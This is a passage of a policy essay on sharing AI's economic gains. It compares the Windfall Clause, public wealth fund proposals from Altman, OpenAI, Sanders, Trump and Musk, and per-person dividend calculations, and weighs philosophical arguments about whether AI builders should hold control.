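Even a firm that kept its promise might owe nothing when people most needed the money. The thresholds apply to each firm separately, so the public would get much less if several firms shared the market. If four firms each made a profit of 0.9% of gross world product, or about $4.5 trillion in total, they would owe about $40 billion between them. A single firm with the same total profit would owe $668 billion, even though workers could lose just as many jobs in either case.

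If competition pushed prices down further, the firms might not reach even the first threshold. Customers would gain from lower prices, but people who had lost their wages might not be able to buy much. The clause also wouldn't pay the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack carried out before any developer had made a large profit. O'Keefe and colleagues say that other policies would have to deal with cases like these, so a government couldn't treat a signed clause as a substitute for unemployment insurance or liability rules.

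### Who would hand out the money?

The pseudonymous writer Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause could make a race more dangerous by giving the winner's chief executive a vast charitable budget. A chief executive who owns 10% of a firm has a claim to 10% of its profits. A clause that takes half the profits would cut that claim to 5%, but the chief executive might also direct the half that goes to charity. Someone with strong political views could easily prefer this, and rivals who disagreed with those views would be even more desperate to win.

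This challenges the assumption, in the model by Bova and colleagues, that every firm feels the same way about the donations. If the winner values its chosen causes as much as its own profits, and the losers dislike the winner's donations as much as its profits, the clause has no effect on safety. If the losers dislike the donations more, the firms take greater risks than without a clause.

Larks suggests that all the firms could name the same recipients in advance, such as every person in equal shares. This would largely solve the problem, since no chief executive would gain influence over the money by winning. O'Keefe and colleagues already propose giving the money to bodies outside the firm. Their three designs are a fund whose experts choose the projects that improve people's lives most for the money, a body that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, and a trust with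 every living person as an equal beneficiary. When a reader pointed out that the money would go to outside bodies, Larks replied that the firm's managers would still have a lot of influence over who ran them.

The right to sue would help here. Beneficiaries of the trust could take its trustees to court, and the expert fund could give an outside organisation a contractual right to sue the fund's managers.

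No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause, but a nonprofit called the Windfall Trust has worked on how to distribute a windfall if one arrives. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, describes a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity. The trust would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and then raise the minimum over time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the aim is a worldwide safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

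Cheng, in *Windfall Trust*, now describes the organisation more broadly, as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic changes AI brings, partly by publishing articles and a newsletter. That may be a sensible use of its time, since no firm has promised it a windfall to distribute.

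## How would a public wealth fund pay an AI dividend?

Under a Windfall Clause, the public gets money only if a firm's profits become enormous. A public wealth fund would own shares from the start, so its wealth would grow whenever investors valued AI companies more highly, even before the companies made a profit.

The idea has supporters who agree on little else, including Sam Altman, Donald Trump and the democratic socialist senator Bernie Sanders. They disagree about how much of the AI companies the public should own and whether the public should help run them.

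### How the fund gets its shares

The cheapest way for a government to acquire shares is to receive them as a gift. If a company with 95 shares issues five more to the fund, the fund owns 5% and everyone else's stake shrinks by a twentieth. If one shareholder donates five existing shares instead, the other shareholders' stakes stay the same.

A government could also levy a tax that companies pay in shares. This suits AI companies, which can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and still have little cash to spare. The tax still costs their shareholders, who end up owning less of the company.

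If the government buys shares at the market price, taxpayers take the risk and gain only if the shares return more than the government pays to borrow. The United States got its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in roughly this way in August 2025, when it converted grants into stock at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware. The shares had risen nearly 400% by the following July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), but chip stocks in general had also soared. A fund that bought at the top of a boom could do very badly.

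Finally, a legislature could order companies to hand over shares. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, so shareholders who received nothing would almost certainly sue. A very high tax payable in shares would have much the same effect, and a court might have to decide whether it was really a tax.

### How shares become payments

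Like Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a public wealth fund might receive few dividends from fast-growing companies and have to sell shares to raise cash.

The fund could pass on only the dividends it receives, which would protect its holdings but might give people nothing for years. It could instead pay out a fixed percentage of its value. At 5%, a fund worth $1 trillion would pay $50 billion. If its shares then fell by 40%, the next payment would be $30 billion, or $46 billion if the rule used the fund's average value over five years. Shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, have fallen by nearly as much. They were listed in June 2026, and by mid-October they were 35% below their peak.

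A 5% rule is also fairly generous, because the fund would have to earn 5% a year plus inflation to keep its real value.

The government then has to choose who gets the money. It could pay every resident the same amount, pay only adults or only children, or pay more to people who have lost work to AI. Anthropic's proposal for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", quoted by Axios, is similar to the last option. It would give everyone some capital but prioritize people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

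### Altman's yearly levy

Altman proposed a much larger fund in 2021 than the one OpenAI discusses now. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he argued that AI would move income from workers to the owners of companies and land, so governments should tax those assets instead of wages. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value every year in shares. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of private land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund every year.

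A 2.5% annual levy compounds, so the original owners would hold about 78% of the company after ten years and half after 27. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026 equals about two years of this levy.

Altman's plan would also have spread the shares widely. Even if the public eventually owned half of a company, each person would have very few votes and could sell the shares, so founders would probably have stayed in charge for a long time.

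### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a policy paper that called for a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, and The Decoder reports that the proceeds would go directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company has since given grants to 14 outside projects that test and develop these ideas, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

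OpenAI had been more specific in private talks with the Trump administration. Altman first raised the idea of a government stake in early 2025, and in July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the two sides had discussed 5% of OpenAI. TechSpot reports that Altman and other executives want each leading American AI company to put 5% of its equity into a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $43 billion at its valuation at the time.

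A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the talks were "very preliminary". They would probably need an act of Congress to succeed. The Intel stake relied on a law that already gave the government money to spend on chipmakers, and no similar law exists for AI developers.

Trump seems to like the idea. In June he told reporters that a partnership between AI companies and the American public "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His motives are partly political, since he added that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. But the White House has not announced how large a stake it wants or what it would do with one. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, another name for a public wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the equity into Trump Accounts, the investment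 accounts for children that the government launched in July.

Trump had already ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that no such fund exists and that a president can't create one by executive order.

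### Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would require AI companies to issue enough new shares for the government to own 50% of every class of their stock. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, or advanced robots. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%.

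A company such as Google, which does much more than AI, would first have to split off its AI business. The separated company could not be "held by" any firm in another line of business. Read literally, that rule might also force Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

The bill justifies this with a contribution claim on behalf of the public, describing AI as a public resource because developers built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway financed their funds from natural resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the US government doesn't own or control the AI companies. Sanders could reply that the companies didn't own most of their training data either. But people all over the world created that material, and his fund would pay only Americans.

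*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the fund would start with about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. It also says the law would "guarantee" that AI's gains improve everyone's life. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. Congress would still have to approve the money every year, and it could spend all of it on services instead of a dividend.

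The source of the cash is also unclear. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to cover it, since the fund would own only half of their shares. That is nearly three times what Nvidia is on course to earn this year. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, but it doesn't forbid sales. Selling would reduce the fund's share of the votes below half, so it would often have to choose between paying people and keeping its power over the companies.

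The company would owe the fund another share for each new one it issued to an investor or employee, even though Sanders calls the tax "one-time". Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and private owners hold half of it. It raises $10 billion from new investors and gives the fund a matching number of shares for nothing. If the company is then worth $110 billion, private shareholders have $55 billion. The new investors need $10 billion of that to break even, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They would agree to the sale only if they expected the new money to add at least $20 billion to the company's value. This would be a serious obstacle for companies that depend on outside investors to pay for computing power, though they could still borrow or reinvest their profits.

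The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill had no cosponsors in June. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

### Musk's promise to children

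Musk plans to give out shares without using a fund. On October 19, 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, he recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" and promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) estimates that shares for about 73 million children would be worth $10.66 billion. Musk called this the first of many gifts but did not explain how he would deliver the shares.

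Trump Accounts would be the obvious place to put the shares. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had already promised in July to donate one share each to the accounts of more than two million children (Hoffman, 2026). But the law requires the accounts to invest in funds that track a stock index, and the Treasury has not explained how they could accept shares in a single company (Quartz, 2026). If the accounts had to sell the shares and buy an index fund, the children would own small stakes in hundreds of companies, most of which don't develop AI. The gift also wouldn't be an AI dividend in the usual sense, because it provides no regular income and children generally can't withdraw money from the accounts before they turn 18.

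### The proposals compared

Of these proposals, only Sanders's is a bill.

| Proposal | Source of the shares | Who would vote them | What people would get | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Yearly levy of 2.5% of each large company's value | Individual citizens, if anyone | Yearly money and shares for every adult | An essay |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Donations, perhaps 5% of each leading company | Not decided | Returns paid directly to citizens | Early talks in July 2026 |
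| Trump administration, 2026 | A small stake of unstated size | Not decided | A share of AI's success, perhaps through children's accounts | No published plan |
| Sanders, 2026 | New shares equal to half of every class | A federal commission | Cash or services worth up to 5% of the fund a year | In a Senate committee since June 2026 |
| Musk, 2026 | Donated SpaceX stock | Not stated | One share for each child | A pledge for 2027 |

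OpenAI's plan would leave the builders in charge. A donated 5% stake without votes would give the government no say. Even ordinary voting stock would give it little, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint all of OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's founders would still have a majority of the general vote.

Sanders's bill would give the government some control over AI companies as well as a share of the benefits. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders has said that the government would use its votes and an equal number of board seats to block harmful decisions. The tax covers every class of stock, including the special shares described earlier. OpenAI would therefore have to give the government as many Class N shares as the Foundation has, so the Foundation could no longer choose the board alone. Anthropic would have to issue a second founders' share and a second Class T share, so neither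 the founders nor the trustees could outvote the government.

Half of the votes is enough to stop a proposal but not to pass one. If a board split evenly over releasing a model, the existing managers could still release it unless they needed the board's approval. The government also couldn't dismiss a chief executive without winning over at least one other director.

### Can a government own the companies it regulates?

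DeHaven mainly objects that a government can't be neutral towards AI companies if it owns a stake in them and also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". If a regulator delayed an OpenAI model and the company lost a tenth of its value, a 5% public stake would lose about $4 billion and a 50% stake about $43 billion. Any payment based on the stake's value would fall too. To avoid such losses, officials might look for reasons to approve the model.

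The government already has a similar conflict of interest, because it takes 21% of companies' profits in federal corporate tax. Few people think this makes it unable to regulate them. A nonvoting 5% stake would add fairly little to that conflict, and $4 billion is a tiny part of the federal budget.

But a government that owns shares in OpenAI alone has a reason to favour it over rivals, whereas one that taxes every AI company can still collect revenue if OpenAI's customers move to a rival. Taking the same percentage stake in every leading company would reduce this problem, though the government would still have a reason to protect them from new competitors. Sending people regular cheques would also make the conflict of interest more political, since voters might blame the regulator when the cheques shrank.

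Sanders sees ownership as a way to regulate AI companies. The seven members of his commission would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders couldn't sue directors chosen by the commission for putting these goals ahead of profit. Commissioners couldn't own AI stock or take a job at an AI company for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes and couldn't use those votes to coordinate competing companies.

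These rules are sensible, but the appointment process is a weakness. The president would pick every commissioner from lists from the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader. A party that held all three positions would choose the whole commission. At most four members could belong to the same party, but the others could be sympathetic independents. That party would then have half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

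A government could instead build its own AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) favors this approach and cites Apertus, a publicly developed Swiss model. Apertus is far less capable than the best commercial models but more transparent, and its supporters hope that public competitors will push companies to behave better. Building public AI would avoid the conflict of interest in owning companies the government regulates, though the government would then be regulating its own competitors.

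### Would companies be buying lighter rules?

OpenAI's offer became public while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that the two companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

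The timing isn't strong evidence of this, because Altman first suggested a stake more than a year before the dispute over releases. But the administration has made deals of this kind. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences. A safety rule would be much less effective if a company could avoid it by handing over stock.

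A law could prevent such bargains by requiring the same contribution from every company above a certain size. No company would then have anything to offer in exchange for special treatment. A voluntary gift could also be fairly safe if it were irrevocable and the company made it before asking for any decision. The worst arrangement would be one in which companies donated a little more each year and could stop if they disliked a new rule.

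### Who bears the losses?

If AI stocks crash, the public's shares will crash too. Sanders's office replies that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is roughly right for shares that were donated or collected as a tax, since the government would have paid nothing for them and would owe nothing if they became worthless. If the government had bought the shares, taxpayers would lose what they had paid. Either way, people who had come to rely on a yearly payment would suffer, probably when many were also losing money on their pensions.

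The public could lose more if the government tried to rescue its investment. The Decoder notes that a bailout of OpenAI becomes more likely once the government owns part of it. Sanders's bill bans using the fund's money to rescue AI companies, but it couldn't stop a later Congress from using other money.

### Whose shares would OpenAI give away?

If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, all its owners would bear the cost in proportion to their stakes. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company, would contribute about $11 billion of a $43 billion gift. If the Foundation provided all the shares instead, it would lose nearly a fifth of its stake and OpenAI's investors would lose nothing. The company could then take credit for a gift to the public, even though a charity already held those shares for the public's benefit.

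The transfer might still help people. The Foundation is spending about 0.5% of its wealth a year, so a fund that paid out 5% would get money to them much faster. But the Foundation exists to benefit all of humanity, and the fund would benefit only Americans. A donation that excluded the Foundation's shares would avoid this problem, if Microsoft and the other investors were willing to cover the whole cost.

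### A fund or a profits tax?

When the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston heard about OpenAI's offer, he wrote, "JUST. TAX. THEM." A profits tax is much like a nonvoting stake. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion because they expect no profits for five years and very large ones after that. A 5% stake is worth $50 billion today. An extra 5% tax on whatever would otherwise go to shareholders is also worth about $50 billion, because it takes the same fraction of the same money.

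The stake is more useful early on because the fund could sell some shares and start paying people at once, while the tax would bring in nothing for five years. A stake is also harder to avoid than a tax. A company can lower its tax bill by moving profits to another country, but it can't easily deprive the fund of money without doing the same to its other shareholders.

A tax is better if nobody knows which companies will profit from AI. Much of the money might go to drug companies or insurers that use AI well, and a 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would give the public none of it. A tax on all corporate profits would cover those companies automatically. It also wouldn't require a commission to manage shares, and Congress could raise the rate if AI profits turned out to be enormous.

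A government could use both a public wealth fund and taxes. OpenAI's April paper also proposed higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. But a company with no profits yet can support a profits tax much more easily than it can give up 5% of its stock.

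## How much would each person receive?

A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each person it is meant for a few dollars a year or less if the money were divided equally, and so would a foundation with $200 billion.

This section compares the schemes by taking the market value of each stake, assuming that its owner pays out 4% of that value each year, and dividing the payout by the number of recipients. A fund with varied investments can usually pay out about 4% a year without shrinking after inflation, but a fund that owns only one or two AI companies can't be relied on to do so. In late 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people and the United States about 343 million.

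The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. A 4% payout would be $8 billion, or 96 cents for each person on Earth.

OpenAI's valuation has risen since then. Investors valued it at $852 billion when it raised money in March, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). By early November, they valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). If the value of the Foundation's stake grew in proportion, it is now worth about $290 billion.

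Anthropic's shares, which sold for $83 at the November offering, traded at around $120 on December 3. That day, 每经网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) valued the whole company at $1.57 trillion and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion, although the share prices they reported were only 3% apart. The lower figure seems to leave out some of the stock, perhaps the nonvoting shares. The table uses $2.2 trillion because it implies about 18 billion shares, which fits the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price.

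| Stake | Earlier value | Per person, world | Per person, US | Latest value | Per person, world | Per person, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $200 billion (September) | $0.96 | $23 | $290 billion | $1.40 | $34 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 847 million shares | $70 billion (November, at $83) | $0.34 | $8 | $102 billion | $0.49 | $12 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion (March) | $0.21 | $5 | $63 billion | $0.30 | $7 |
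| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.18 trillion (March and November) | $5.67 | $137 | $1.73 trillion | $8.31 | $201 |
| Windfall Clause payment on a $3 trillion profit, saved and paid out at 4% | $359 billion (hypothetical) | $1.73 | $42 | No change | $1.73 | $42 |
| The same payment, spent in the year it arrives | $359 billion (hypothetical) | $43 | $1,046 | No change | $43 | $1,046 |

The Windfall Clause has two rows because it would produce a yearly payment, not a stake, and a distributor could either hand out each payment at once or build up a fund. An annual profit of $3 trillion is about 12 times what Nvidia is on course to earn this year. Under the clause, Nvidia's projected profit would produce about 15 cents for each person in the world.

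Raising the payout rate from 4% to 5% would increase each payment in the table by only a quarter. If the world's people owned all of OpenAI and Anthropic in equal shares, each person would have stock worth about $416, and a 4% payout would give them $17 a year.

Anthropic's Fund and the pledges by the company's founders and employees total roughly 20% of the company, worth about $405 billion at $120 a share. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's stake brings the total to almost $700 billion, enough to pay each person in the world $3.35 a year. Much of that is uncertain because the co-founders can withdraw their pledges. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) reports that Anthropic's final prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding.

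### What a $1,000 dividend would take

Paying every US resident $1,000 a year would cost $343 billion. A fund that pays out 4% a year would need about $8.6 trillion to cover that. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $3.45 trillion, so owning both outright would give the government less than half of what it needed.

The next table shows how much the two companies would have to be worth for public stakes of different sizes to reach $8.6 trillion.

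| Public stake in both companies | Combined value needed | Multiple of today's value | Yearly growth needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $172 trillion | 50 | 48% |
| 10% | $86 trillion | 25 | 38% |
| 25% | $34 trillion | 10 | 26% |
| 50% | $17 trillion | 5 | 17% |

At a 5% stake, the two companies would have to be worth more than the world's annual output of about $126 trillion. If investors paid $25 for each dollar of annual profit, the companies would need profits of almost $7 trillion a year. Two firms that each earned half of that would owe about $890 billion between them under the illustrative Windfall Clause rates, using 2026 thresholds, which is more than twice what the 5% stake would pay. When profits are modest, a small stake pays more than the clause.

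Growth of 17% a year is far more plausible. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $500 billion to $1.25 trillion in about a year, though part of the increase was cash from new investors. Few companies this large have kept growing that fast for a decade.

Senator Sanders's office reaches $1,000 per person with a smaller fund, $7 trillion, by assuming a 5% payout. At 4%, his fund would pay about $816 per person. His bill also covers many more companies. For half of their stock to be worth $7 trillion, they would have to be worth $14 trillion in total, about four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

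### Turning shares into cash

The payments in the first table assume that someone can turn 4% of each stake into cash every year. The OpenAI Foundation has so far paid out much less. Its grants in 2025 came to about half a cent per person worldwide, although it held its new stake for only the last two months of the year. The $1 billion it has approved since then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), is about 12 cents per person, and it has paid only part of that.

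Share prices also move too quickly for anyone to plan around a single day's value. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's stock traded at $73.85 in late November. At that price Anthropic's Fund was worth about $63 billion. Less than two weeks later it was worth $102 billion, though Anthropic had given it nothing more.

Most of the cash would have to come from selling stock. A fund that sold 4% of its shares every year would have about two-thirds of them left after ten years. To keep its payments level, it would need the share price to rise by a little over 4% a year, plus inflation.

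A public fund that owned half of OpenAI would have to sell $25 billion of its stock a year to pay out 4%, which could be difficult. OpenAI recently tried to sell about $30 billion of stock. It had already lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but some investors still reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). By early November it had secured about $11 billion. The $1.25 trillion valuation assumes that all the other shares are worth the price those investors paid for less than 1% of the company.

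A fund could sell more stock on the stock market than to private investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it raised $119.5 billion. But that was the largest listing ever, and a fund with half of Anthropic would have to find buyers for another $44 billion of stock every year. If regular sales lowered the price by 20%, the fund's payments and the value of every other charity's Anthropic stock would also fall by 20%. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that charities could push the price down by selling shares the founders have donated.

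Payments would also grow more slowly if the companies sold new shares, because that would dilute the public's stake. Anthropic's Fund received 5% of the company's stock, based on a June 30 count that included shares the company might later have to issue. Anthropic then sold about 1.4 billion new shares, which by itself would reduce the 5% to about 4.6%. If new stock sales reduced a 50% public stake in OpenAI and Anthropic to a third, the companies would have to be worth 7.5 times as much as today, instead of five times, to support the $1,000 dividend.

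Anthropic's board can offset some of this with its optional additions of up to 2%. According to 日本時事新聞, the steps compound, and the first is at a share price of $124.50. A step counts only if the price stays above it for most of a six-month period. With one full addition at $124.50, the Fund would be worth about $150 billion and could pay each person in the world 72 cents a year.

### Benefits that people don't have to divide

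Dividing by the population understates the value of some spending. The OpenAI Foundation is giving $125 million for scientific datasets, which comes to 1.5 cents a person and would be useless as a payment. But any number of researchers can use the same data, and a new treatment developed from it could be worth thousands of dollars to each patient who needs it.

This is a good reason for a foundation to fund research instead of sending people cheques. The value of the research is harder to estimate, since most projects fail and a successful drug may be too expensive for many of the people who need it.

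Some public benefits also come from the companies' ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits among the things the company pays for outside the Fund. Customers also gain when AI makes legal advice or tutoring cheaper, and they may gain far more than from any dividend in the first table. But they would get those savings without a fund, and cheap AI services are worth less to someone who has just lost a salary.

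### Who counts as everyone?

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the challenge in a world of lasting job losses would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", according to Fortune (2026). The size of each share depends on whom "everyone" includes. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so limiting a dividend to Americans would make each payment about 24 times as large. Raising the public's stake from about 2% to 50% would increase payments by about the same factor.

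OpenAI and Anthropic both have missions to benefit humanity, but the American proposals for public wealth funds would pay only people in the United States. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, the OpenAI Foundation's agreement with California requires it to hold its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians. At the latest valuation, a 4% payout from the Foundation would be $1.40 for each person in the world, $34 for each American or nearly $300 for each Californian.

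A national fund makes practical sense because a government can tax the companies within its reach, it already has ways to pay its residents, and its voters have to approve the plan. O'Keefe and colleagues see taxes as limited because they mainly benefit the taxing country's own citizens, and designed the Windfall Clause to help people everywhere.

The people who most need help may live outside the United States. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many poor countries have hoped to grow richer through industries that rely on cheap labour, and AI could take away that advantage. Few of those countries have an AI company whose shares they could put into a fund of their own. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to automation would get nothing from a fund that paid only Americans, even if American AI companies profited from the automation.

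The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, has the most explicit plan for paying people across borders. It wants a worldwide basic income that starts with the poorest, but no company has promised it the money. Anthropic has proposed a source of money for its Fund, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) noted that the company had not decided who would receive payments. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement suggests "direct distributions to specific populations" without restricting them to one country. According to 日本時事新聞, the Fund's first managers will be three of Anthropic's co-founders and the chair of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Until the board approves rules for the Fund, it will decide on any payments itself.

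Those managers would have little reason to pay everyone equally. Sending each person in the world 49 cents could easily cost more than the payment itself. The same $4 billion a year would give a million displaced workers about $4,000 each.

A larger fund could make a real difference to very poor people even if it did little for the average person. Roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If a fund owned half of OpenAI and Anthropic and paid 4% of its value to them each year, each person would receive about $86 a year. That is around a month's income for someone at that level, and probably worth more than that because a dollar buys more in poor countries.

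Paying everyone in the world $1,000 a year would cost $8.3 trillion annually, or 6.6% of the world's annual output. A fund that paid out 4% a year would need to hold about $208 trillion to cover this. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be enough only if the two companies became 120 times as valuable as they are now.

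## Is a share of the money enough if people have no say?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic became valuable enough to pay every person on Earth $1,000 a year, hardly any of those people would have a vote on what the companies built. Whether that would be fair depends on this argument:

1. The builders' contribution gives them a claim to control AI.
2. People's equality gives everyone a claim to AI's benefits.
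3. Control and benefits are different goods, so builders can have one without depriving anyone of the other.
4. Builder control with shared benefits can therefore meet both claims.

The argument fails if people who contribute earn pay but not power, if people are entitled as equals to a say as well as money, or if whoever has control also decides what the benefits are.

### The case for leaving control with the builders

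In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that people can come to own something nobody owned before, provided that losing the use of it doesn't leave others worse off. He adapts this condition, the Lockean proviso, from the 17th-century philosopher John Locke. Someone who would otherwise break the proviso can still keep the thing if they compensate the people who lose out.

Nozick's closest example to an AI company is a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Sick people may be desperate for the drug, but he hasn't taken anything from them. They can still buy the same chemicals, and without him there would be no drug. If an AI model is like the drug, its builders can decide who uses it and what to charge.

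This supports builder control but not shared benefits. The researcher doesn't owe the public a dividend, so an AI company that paid one would be making a gift. The proviso also wouldn't help most people who lost work to AI, because Nozick says it doesn't cover losses to a competitor. A translator whose customers switched to an AI model would have no claim against the developer.

Nozick limits what owners can do with something that others need and can't get elsewhere. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner can't charge whatever he likes, even though he didn't cause the drought. A similar limit would apply to an AI company that bought nearly all of a region's electricity, but not to one that merely had the best model.

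He would also put a time limit on patents, because someone else would usually have invented the same thing later. By that reasoning, an AI company has little claim to stop others from using a capability its rivals were about to reach anyway, though it could still control its own model.

Philosophers disagree about what "worse off" means here. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes two readings. The undemanding one compares people's situation with a world that has no ownership, while the demanding one compares it with a world that lacks only the particular piece of ownership in question. Suppose a company buys the rights to a river for a data centre and farmers downstream lose their crops. The farmers are still much better off than they would be in a world without property, so the undemanding reading allows the purchase. The demanding reading would require the company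 to compensate them. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, argues that the proviso prevents anyone from owning natural resources. That would make AI companies' claim doubtful from the start, because they need a great deal of land, metal and energy.

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, gives a different reason why people might not be entitled to a say. He holds that people have a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them produces the best results overall. He thinks nobody, whether noble or ordinary citizen, is born with a right to a share of power.

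Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, imagines three experienced climbers and two beginners, all strangers, roped together high on a mountain. The beginners want an equal vote on the route because the decision affects everyone equally. Arneson thinks the experienced climbers should decide, because the beginners' votes would make the decisions worse and could get people killed.

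AI developers may be like the experienced climbers, since they know more than the public about what their models can do. But everyone on the rope wants to get down safely, whereas people want different things from AI, and knowing how to train a model doesn't help much in choosing between them. Unlike the climbers, developers also stand to make billions of dollars by moving quickly.

Arneson's view gives no weight to contribution either. It implies that if a public regulator would make better decisions than the people who built a model, the regulator should decide. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it usually produces better results than the alternatives.

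A more hopeful case for the compromise is that AI might create so much wealth that even slightly generous builders could meet everyone's needs. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider a future in which AI greatly surpasses people at almost all work. They calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. Today's economy would have to grow about 53-fold to fund the same payment.

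Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a rich world, whether the powerful gave anything away would matter more than whether they gave 1% or 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. It could come from many people who each had some influence, or from one extremely powerful person who cared a little about everyone else.

But they think power would still matter. They point out that most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. So they want everyone to keep a decent degree of control over their own life and immediate circumstances. Builders could run their companies without threatening that, unless control of the companies came to give them control of everything else.

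### Does building something earn power over others?

The sister who planted apple trees in the family field may deserve more of the apples, and perhaps the right to decide when to prune. But suppose she wants to spray a pesticide that would double the crop but also drift into her siblings' homes. Giving each of them an extra crate of apples wouldn't entitle her to spray without asking them.

The political scientist Robert Dahl raises a similar objection to ordinary companies in *A Preface to Economic Democracy*. According to a review in the magazine *Commonweal*, he argues that people's right to govern themselves extends to businesses and outweighs property-based arguments for letting owners control corporations. The review also points out that a capitalist's authority over production comes from contracts, not from property. For example, someone who leases a factory to a workers' cooperative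 still owns the building and collects rent, but the cooperative runs the factory.

Dahl's argument mainly supports a vote for employees, because they take orders from managers. Anthropic's employees have a say only on certain matters, so he would presumably want them to have more. His argument extends to the public only if an AI company governs people who don't work for it. Setting the price of a chatbot doesn't seem like governing, but deciding how much risk of a catastrophe everyone must live with is much closer to it.

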